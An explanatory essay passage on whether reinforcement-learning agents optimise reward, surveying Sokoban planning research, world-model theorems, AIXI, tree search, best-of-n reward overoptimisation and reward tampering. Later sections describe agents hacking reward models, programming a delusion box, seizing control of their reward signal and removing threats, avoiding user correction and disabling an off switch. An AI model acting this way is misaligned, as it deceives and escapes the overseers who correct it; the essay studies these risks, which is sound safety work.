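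It is less clear whether this planning counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several complete plans and picks the highest, and they concluded with low confidence that it doesn't. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later analysed the network's individual weights. They found that parts of its internal state store routes directly, with each part covering one direction of movement. Some weights extend a route by a square in its direction of travel, which amounts to part of a learned model of how boxes move. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes for a box conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network therefore chooses between candidate routes, but without building an explicit tree of moves as a program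 like AlphaZero does.

The agent also relies on these stored routes. When the researchers cleared the memory of the 59 channels that hold them, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Clearing a random 37 of those channels lowered it by 41.3%, while clearing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

All this planning took place in a network whose grid-like state suits a game on a grid. Guez and colleagues also built a version without that layout, which solved only 74% of levels, and a similar simple network did not improve with extra time. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

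### What the plans are about

The plans in Sokoban concern boxes and targets, and record where a box will go next. Targets strengthen a stored route, obstacles weaken it, and the network uses these strengths to choose between conflicting routes. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strengths to the values in Q-learning. In that sense the network compares routes by a learned value, but this value leaves out part of the training reward.

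The missing part is the penalty for each step. In the training that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, every step carried a penalty of 0.1, so a planner that scored routes by their full expected reward would give a longer route a lower score. In this network, the strength of a stored route doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects its box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

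The network does estimate its return, because the training method requires a critic. But Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably gets its estimate by counting the squares on the planned routes. If so, the plan determines the estimate, not the other way round. They regard the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They note that its values differ from the training reward, though harmlessly.

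Without further training, the network also couldn't respond to a change in reward, because its policy takes only the sequence of board images as input. If its owners froze it and began to reward boxes in corners, the board would look the same, and the network would go on flexibly planning routes to the targets.

The Sokoban network plans without responding to reward, whereas the bandit networks respond to reward but may not plan. Gwern's stronger conclusion is that model-free training can yield a policy with reward as its target. Such a policy would need to predict the results of its actions and rank them by reward, which the bandit networks may do in a very simple setting. The Sokoban work makes such a policy more plausible because it shows that policy gradients can train a network to plan, but it also shows that the planning can be directed at the task instead of reward.

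### Competence requires a world model

A policy can't compare the results of its actions without some way of predicting them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities are fixed. The environment has no reward function, and the agent instead receives a goal as input, such as "reach the bin, then release the can, then return to the door". The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of such steps the agent has to complete in order. A goal may also offer alternative sequences, and completing any one of them is enough.

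The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ means that, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

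Take a transition that happens half the time, so $P = 0.5$, and an agent with a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$ on goals up to depth $n = 51$. The bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 0.9}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{45}} \approx 0.105.$$

Someone with access to the policy could therefore place this probability between about 0.39 and 0.61. An agent that fails much more often can still have an accurate model if it handles longer goals. With $\delta = 0.9$, the same bound requires a depth of 451.

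The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the litter robot's grip succeeds with some unknown probability. The experimenter tells the robot to either turn left first and then have at most $k$ successes in ten grips, or turn right first and then have more than $k$. The robot's first turn shows which outcome is more likely. If the grip succeeds 70% of the time, an optimal robot turns right for $k = 6$, because more than six successes have a probability of about 65%. It turns left for $k = 7$, because at most seven successes have a probability of about 62%. The value of $k$ at which it changes direction shows that the success rate is about 70%. The experimenter can repeat this for every transition without looking inside the robot.

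Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's worst-case assumption may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

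The bound is much less informative about rare events. For $P = 0.01$, with the same depth and failure rate as before, the bound is about 0.021, roughly twice the probability. A competent robot's policy might therefore encode a lot about grips and bins but very little about an unusual way of getting the button pressed.

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that succeed or fail with their next action. Nobody can narrow down any transition probability from an optimal myopic agent's policy, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose an action that succeeds 90% of the time over one that succeeds 80% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%. Goals with several steps create the pressure to learn a world model in this sense.

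The original proof also assumed an agent that never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For policies that act at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 instead of 0.105 for a depth of 51 and the other figures used above. For agents that don't act at random, the proof needs only goals with two alternatives, and the error shrinks faster with depth, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

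The extension to partly hidden environments is weaker than it sounds because its goals still refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The best policy for these goals makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false.

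### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem supports Gwern and Herd on one point. If every broadly competent agent contains a world model, then "model-free" describes capable policies poorly, even when it accurately describes how they were trained. An argument that relies on the policy having no model will apply to fewer systems as they improve.

But the theorem doesn't connect the model to reward. The agent gets its goals from outside, one at a time, and the theorem is about how well it achieves them. A robot that does well at "clear the floor" and "get the button pressed" must know a good deal about how to do both. That knowledge doesn't determine which one it would choose if nobody gave it a goal, or if its training had left it with a goal of its own.

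The agent also need not use the model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model. Their procedure recovers the model from the agent's choices, so a table listing the right action for every history and goal would yield the same model as an agent that planned ahead. Such a table would be too large to build for a rich environment, so there is good reason to expect real agents to compute some of their answers. Researchers have to look inside a particular agent to find out how it does this, as they did with the Sokoban network.

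## Does an agent that searches at run time optimise reward?

The Sokoban network learned to plan without anyone designing it to. In other agents, engineers write the search into the program, so readers of the code can see how it scores options. Some searches add up predicted rewards, some use the actual result of a game, and some rely on a neural network's estimate. Whether the agent optimises reward depends largely on which scoring method its search uses.

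### AIXI

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Turner grants would optimise reward, scores nothing else. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its decision rule in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

At each step $k$, up to the last step $m$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Each $q$ is a computer program that might describe the environment. Running it on a universal computer $U$ turns a list of actions into a list of observations and rewards. The sum on the right covers every program that reproduces both AIXI's history so far and the imagined future being considered. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The bracket adds up the rewards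 from the current step to step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do next and pick the best action at every later step.

Suppose the litter robot runs on AIXI, has two cans left, and only two programs still fit its history. A 10-bit program predicts a button press for each can in the bin, and a 12-bit program predicts a press for each can in the sack. Their weights give them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Starting with the bin yields an expected $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$ presses, because the robot can switch after a failure. Starting with the sack yields an expected 1.2, so the robot tries the bin. If no press follows, it discards the 10-bit program and puts the next can in the sack.

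AIXI is therefore reward-sensitive by definition. It would also meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser whenever it predicted that pressing its own button would yield more reward than tidying. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

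No computer can run AIXI exactly. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces AIXI's exhaustive lookahead with a sampled one, and Hutter reports that the resulting agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Turner objects that AIXI is a bad way to use computing power and doesn't effectively optimise reward in reality.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

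Monte Carlo tree search makes lookahead practical by using most of its computation on promising actions. It builds a tree of possible futures in rounds. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three stages of each round.

In the *selection* stage, the search starts from the current state and moves down the tree, at each state $s$ taking the action $a$ with the highest value of

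$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N_a}.$$

$Q_a$ is the average value of the futures the search has tried that begin with action $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times it has tried $a$ from $s$, and $n$ is the sum of these counts over all actions. $P_a$ is the probability that a policy network gave $a$ beforehand. The factor $c$ grows slowly with $n$, and with Schrittwieser and colleagues' settings it stays close to 1.25 in a small search. The second term is a bonus for actions to which the network gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

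Say the litter robot is holding a can and has completed 16 rounds:

| Action | Average value $Q$ | Network's probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll forward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Turn left | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Open the gripper | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |

The search selects opening the gripper, which has the lowest average but only one visit. It follows that branch to a state that isn't in the tree yet. In the *expansion* stage it adds this state and estimates its value, say at 0.1. In the *backup* stage it averages the new estimate into every action on the path, so the $Q$ for opening the gripper falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Its selection score drops to 0.59, so the next round selects rolling forward. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot usually takes the action with the most visits.

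With enough rounds, the search converges to the best policy for its model. Noughts and crosses has at most 362,880 orders of play, so a computer can follow each one to the end and score it by the true result. Such a program maximises reward in its simulator, and it adapts at once if the scoring changes.

### What AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer score

A game of Go is far too long for this. AlphaZero, in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), has a network that takes a position and produces move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The value estimates the final result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

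$$(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities that the search produced. The third keeps the parameters small. AlphaZero is given the rules, so when a line of play reaches the end of the game, the simulator supplies the true result. If the line stops earlier, the search uses the network's prediction of the result.

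MuZero, the system that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, doesn't get the rules and learns its own model. From an internal state and an imagined action, the model predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. The internal state doesn't have to resemble the real board, as long as it supports good predictions of rewards, values and moves. An imagined path of $l$ steps scores

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^{l} v,$$

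where every $r$ and the final $v$ are predictions. Even when an imagined game has ended, MuZero uses its predicted value instead of the true result.

This formula suggests how an agent would behave in a devaluation test. Suppose a litter robot plans this way, and engineers update only its reward predictor to say that the sack now earns the press. If the sack is within the planned steps, the new reward enters the sum immediately and the robot goes there. If the sack is further away, the score depends on $v$, which training fitted to the old rule, and the robot still heads for the bin. So the same frozen agent can be goal-directed about nearby rewards and habitual about distant ones.

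Agents like Dreamer mostly use the world model during training. EPFL's lecture slides *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* describe them as collecting experience, learning a model from it, and training a policy on experience that the model generates. The training method can be an ordinary model-free one such as PPO. The trained policy may then act without using the model. In that case, it is like any other frozen policy, and updating the reward predictor wouldn't affect its behaviour until it was trained again.

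Researchers call all three systems model-based, but the label doesn't require an agent to search when it acts. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any method that uses a model and learns a policy or value function for the whole problem.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

Turner and Gwern disagree about AlphaZero. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its "optimization power" comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, as in AIXI. He doesn't think AlphaZero as a whole meets this condition, because its search relies on a network that learned from past rewards how to evaluate positions. That network may have come to value something that correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. He also points out that AlphaZero plays extremely well without search.

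Gwern regards the network as a cache, which stores search results so that the program doesn't have to repeat the work. If the search tree grows large enough, it reaches the real ends of games, and the true results override any errors in the network. He notes that Go and chess programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning, not on the margin. He also thinks it doesn't matter how the system was trained, since an AlphaZero whose parameters came from evolution strategies would still search for wins.

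Gwern and Turner partly rely on different senses of "optimise reward". Gwern's remark that the network's values come from reward is about training on reward, and his convergence argument is about high return. Turner asks what the system would pursue if reward no longer coincided with its usual correlates, which is closer to his definition of a reward optimiser. The sacrifices help show whether the system pursues winning or capturing pieces, and they count against Turner's example. But they can't show whether it pursues winning or the reward for winning, because in chess it can't get one without the other.

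Reward-sensitivity would be easier to test. One could freeze AlphaZero's network and change the simulator so that losing scored 1 and winning scored −1. Late in a game, the search would reach finished positions and steer towards a loss. In the opening, nearly all its scores would come from the frozen network, which would still rate winning positions highly. AlphaZero would therefore probably build a winning position and try to lose only once its search could reach the end of the game. A larger search would make it switch earlier. MuZero, whose search never looks up a true result, wouldn't switch at all without further training. Gwern's comparison with a cache leads to the same conclusion, because cached results are reliable only while the function that produced them stays the same.

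The benefit of search varies by game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's play in Go kept improving up to about 10 seconds of search per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games it improved only slightly and levelled off at around 100 rounds of search. It played well there even with a single round, which amounts to following the policy network. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found that looking just two steps ahead was surprisingly strong even in Go. These results support Turner's view that much of the skill is in the network. They don't show that the network pursues something other than reward, since it learned by imitating a search that scored actions by predicted reward.

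Gwern's convergence argument also requires a simulator that returns the true reward for any imagined future. Such a simulator exists for board games but not for a robot in a house. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post, considers agents that can learn about reward only by receiving it. It argues that such an agent plans to satisfy its learned values, which generally don't amount to "maximize the reward signal". Learning might stop at the first idea that predicts reward well. If the litter robot already predicts presses accurately from the state of the floor, discovering the button's role leaves no prediction error to correct, so learning doesn't make the button itself more attractive. This depends on how the agent assigns credit, and the post accepts that some desire for reward may develop alongside other desires.

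### When the prediction is wrong

A search that maximises predicted reward favours plans whose reward it overestimates. Suppose that tidying is worth 0.9 and the robot's reward model predicts this correctly. The robot also considers some eccentric plans that are worth nothing, but the model has a 2% chance of mistakenly predicting a reward of 1 for each. If the robot considers 10 such plans, there is an 18% chance that at least one is predicted to beat tidying. If it considers 100, the chance is 87%. On average, then, searching through more of these plans raises the predicted reward of the chosen plan and lowers its actual reward.

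The robot in this example trains on reward and plans for predicted reward, yet it collects less reward than a robot that searched less. If it is still learning, it will correct its model each time it gets less reward than it predicted. Gwern relies on this when he says the system eventually fixes its errors. But a robot that has stopped learning will repeat the mistake, and no robot can learn from a mistake that destroys it. Even in Go, where the rules are exact, opponents have beaten KataGo, a superhuman program similar to AlphaZero, by steering it into positions it misjudges.

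### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest search of this kind is *best-of-n sampling*, which uses no tree. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output. The search does not change the language model's parameters.

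If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of $n$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 0.50 for one answer and 0.94 for 16. The same figures apply to ranks for any continuous scores, so the best of 16 is on average at the 94th percentile of what the reward model would give to that language model's answers.

The quality of the chosen answer depends on whether those high scores are accurate. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write it as

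$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at score rank $u$. As $n$ grows, the factor $nu^{n-1}$ concentrates on the very top ranks. At $n=64$, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores.

For example, suppose a reward model gives its top 1% of scores to worthless answers but ranks all other answers perfectly, so that their true quality equals their rank.

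| Answers sampled | Average score rank of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at about 0.81 with ten answers. The flaw would barely change the score on an overall accuracy test, because it affects one answer in a hundred.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured this effect with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models to predict its scores. As they optimised harder against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then levelled off or fell. They measured optimisation by KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The relationship between the two scores was similar for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning,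 so the problem doesn't depend on changing the language model's parameters.

Later work asks how far one can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

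where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation has little true reward left to gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

Whether quality falls depends on the reward model's largest errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, sampling more answers never hurts on average. If extreme errors are common enough, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than a random one as more answers are sampled. If the errors are larger for bad answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

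On real data, they found few such failures. Across 70 combinations of task and scoring method, with 32 answers per prompt, all the failures were in writing code. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, four reward models that saw both question and answer produced no statistically clear decline, but one failed when the researchers hid the question. On the harder problem set, the share of correct answers peaked at $n=4$ and was 6 percentage points lower at $n=256$. These results are reassuring for moderate values of $n$, but 32 answers would rarely reveal a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores.

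Some remedies make the search more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when choosing among answers, and notes that combining several reward models, such as by averaging, reduces the problem without eliminating it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge answers by how often they win a comparison. They find that ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this measure, and propose a variant that provably avoids it.

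Best-of-n fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser well if the reward model's score counts as the reward. It returns a wrong answer with a high score over a correct answer with a low one, and replacing the reward model changes its choices immediately. Yet the language model that writes the answers may have no information about the scores, and the selection step only compares numbers. The system would fail the criteria in Turner's later prediction, because it doesn't try to influence the reward signal.

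### Verifiers and world models

Some systems replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer directly. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the versions that score best. Because the search uses a measured result, such as running time, it has no reward prediction to exploit, but it can still exploit gaps between what the evaluator measures and what its designers wanted.

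AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical proofs and was described in *Nature* in 2025. A network estimates how promising each unfinished proof is, and the proof checker Lean confirms the finished ones. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof bases its scores on both learned predictions and true results.

World models allow similar searches outside games and mathematics. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests that language models also acquire implicit world models, because so much of their training text describes actions and their consequences. But a planner with a world model doesn't have to score plans by reward. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) controls a robot arm by predicting the results of different movements and choosing the movements whose results are closest to a picture of the goal. If the litter robot worked this way, with a picture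 of a clean floor as its goal, a plan to press the button would score no better than a plan to do nothing.

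## Would a planning agent tamper with its own reward?

If a robot plans for button presses with a world model that leaves out the button, the wire and the person in charge of them, it can only find plans that earn presses by putting litter in the bin. If the model includes them, the robot's search can also find plans such as taking the button from the person, which may score higher than tidying because they don't depend on finding litter.

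*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, by changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also leave the program alone and feed it false information. The paper's example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving.

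Under one definition, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event would increase the reward it observes. An agent can meet this definition even if it isn't clever enough to find the actions that would cause the event, or doesn't choose actions by their reward at all.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent with complete control over its own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, the theoretical reward-maximiser. Everything the outside world sends to the agent first passes through a *delusion box*, which the agent can program:

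$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t).$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the world sends at time $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent receives, and the program $d$ is part of the agent's action $a_t$. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Because the observation includes the reward, the agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the highest possible value.

Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

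$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

and possibly sooner. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, 67% confidence is enough. If it expects 0.9, it needs 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident, which is exactly what Turner doubts a capable agent would do.

Agents with goals other than reward can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to see certain observations would program the box to show them, and an agent that tries to predict its next observation would program a predictable sequence. Similarly, a robot that plans towards a picture of a clean floor could hold the picture in front of its camera. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from outputs it wrote itself.

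Ring and Orseau also compare using the box to taking drugs. Unlike a human drug user, the reward-maximising agent can still see the rest of the world clearly, because it has to falsify only its reward. It may need to see clearly to protect its code, since if the environment can alter that code, the box guarantees full reward only as long as the code stays intact. In a simplified version of this case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

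These results follow almost directly from how Ring and Orseau define the agent. Its utility is the number that comes out of the box, and it plans perfectly to maximise that number. The agent isn't trained, so the argument can't show that a learning algorithm would produce one like it.

### The argument from unknown environments

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that if a sufficiently advanced agent plans for the long term and has to learn how its environment works, it will probably interfere with the source of its reward, with catastrophic results.

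Cohen explained the reasoning in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees. Both fit all the data so far, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent discards the distal model and plans to control what the camera sees.

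In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions and discusses where they might fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Possible exception |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | An agent with a narrow task such as chess, which it can do well without asking where reward comes from |
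| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | An agent built to be pessimistic about the unfamiliar, or kept close to imitating people |
| 3. It has no large prior bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. It can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
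| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent physically sealed in with its operator until the episode ends |
| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than a very clever person |

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent will run the test and adopt the proximal model. It will gain control of its reward against its operators' wishes only if the last two also hold.

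Assumptions 3 and 4 depend on each other, as an example with the litter robot shows. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that reward depends on binned litter and a 10% chance that it depends on the button's signal, however the signal arises. Tidying earns 0.8 presses per step and controlling the button would earn 1. A test takes five steps, during which the robot earns nothing, so it costs 4 presses. If the robot plans over $T$ steps, the test is worthwhile when

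$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times (T-5) > 4,$$

which means that $T$ has to be more than 205. A robot that plans 100 steps ahead keeps tidying, while one that plans 1,000 steps ahead runs the test. But if the robot gave the button explanation only one chance in a million, it would have to plan more than 20 million steps ahead before the test was worth running.

### Objections to the argument

Turner's essay implies an objection to the first assumption. An agent that isn't trying to get reward has no particular reason to form hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out from the score what counts as success in each game and then pursue it. Cohen says this amounts to deliberately optimising reward. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider using it elsewhere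 and find that it works there too.

The bandit networks that learned to follow a changing reward support the first half of this reply. The second half is harder to accept, because an agent can use the score as evidence about its task without valuing the score. Suppose the litter robot shows its owner a photograph of a clean floor and gets a press while the floor is filthy. A robot that is trying to collect presses has found an easier way to get them, but one that uses presses to learn what its owner wants should give such presses less weight in future, because it has found that the owner can be fooled.

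Cohen rejects the distinction between valuing reward for itself and pursuing it as a means. He uses "reward" for whatever observations an agent treats as evidence about its goal, and argues that the agent can interfere with those observations in either case. But the ability to interfere doesn't give the agent a reason to, so his conclusion holds only for an agent that defines success as whatever best predicts the reward signal.

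A commenter on the essay accepted that the agent would form the hypothesis but doubted that it would run the experiment. A monk, for example, may realise that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because he foresees that it would change what he cares about. The monk plans well, but he doesn't meet the assumption that the agent judges the experiment by the reward it would bring.

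The podcast's hosts questioned the step from tampering to catastrophe, asking why an agent that could take over the world wouldn't just change its own code or memory, which sounds much easier. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so the change wouldn't bring high reward for long. An agent that wants maximum reward for a million years would also try to remove every remaining threat, and would think it worth great effort to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. This part of the argument depends heavily on the long horizon, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave this way.

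### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues ask whether designers could build a planner that has no reason to tamper. They use a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with the two values swapped. If it passes a tile marked "user", the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent change the values itself, and each tile switches one value between −1 and 1.

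A standard agent switches the diamond parameter to 1, leaves the rock parameter at 1 and collects both kinds of object. It does so because it adds up the rewards it will actually receive, and the reward function in force at that time will compute them. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with an agent that judges every future state by the reward function it has now. At time $k$, with $m$ as the last step, the two objectives are

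$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)}_{\text{standard agent}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)}_{\text{current-reward-function agent}}$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$. The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The second design goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

Suppose there is one rock and one diamond. If the agent switches the diamond parameter and collects both, the first objective gives 2 for each step that both objects stay in the goal area. The second objective gives $1 - 1 = 0$ because it uses the original numbers. Collecting only the rock would give 1, so an agent with the second objective has no reason to touch the switch.

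The agent's response to the user depends on what it predicts about its own future behaviour. One version predicts that it will collect diamonds if the user corrects it. Under its current reward function, collecting diamonds is worth −1 per step and collecting rocks is worth 1, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The other version plans as though it will always follow its current reward function. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects it, and it starts planning to collect diamonds.

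| Agent | What happens to the reward function | What it collects | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The agent sets both parameters to 1 | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Current function, foresees its own change | The agent protects the faulty version | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Current function, ignores its own change | The user corrects it | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

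The rewards in the table are for a grid with one object of each kind. The agent that foresees its own change does worst by the designers' standard, even though it never alters its reward function. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding a correction as a form of tampering. They add that such an agent may still be the better choice if accidental damage to the reward function is a bigger worry than the user being unable to change it.

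These conclusions rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for each step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is then in force.
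- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it tells the agent nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

The agent that ignores changes to itself needs only the first two assumptions. Everitt and colleagues accept that in many settings the assumptions won't fully hold.

They also suggest that ordinary learning algorithms may resemble one version or the other. Q-learning may ignore future changes to the agent, while some variants of Sarsa may take them into account. This fits Langlois and Everitt's experiments, in which Q-learning left the off switch alone and empirical Sarsa disabled it.

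In another design, the agent tries to satisfy the reward function the user intended, which it can't alter, and treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that function is. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It ignores corrections from a source it doesn't trust. This formalises the example of the robot that discounts a press it got with a photograph. However, a designer has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and a mistake could lead the agent to ignore real corrections. The agent's incentive to gather information might also be so strong that it forcefully interrogates the user.

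### Tampering with the input

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still feed that function false observations. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a special tile. A standard agent fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. The fakes don't change the reward function, so an agent that judges plans by its current function could do the same.

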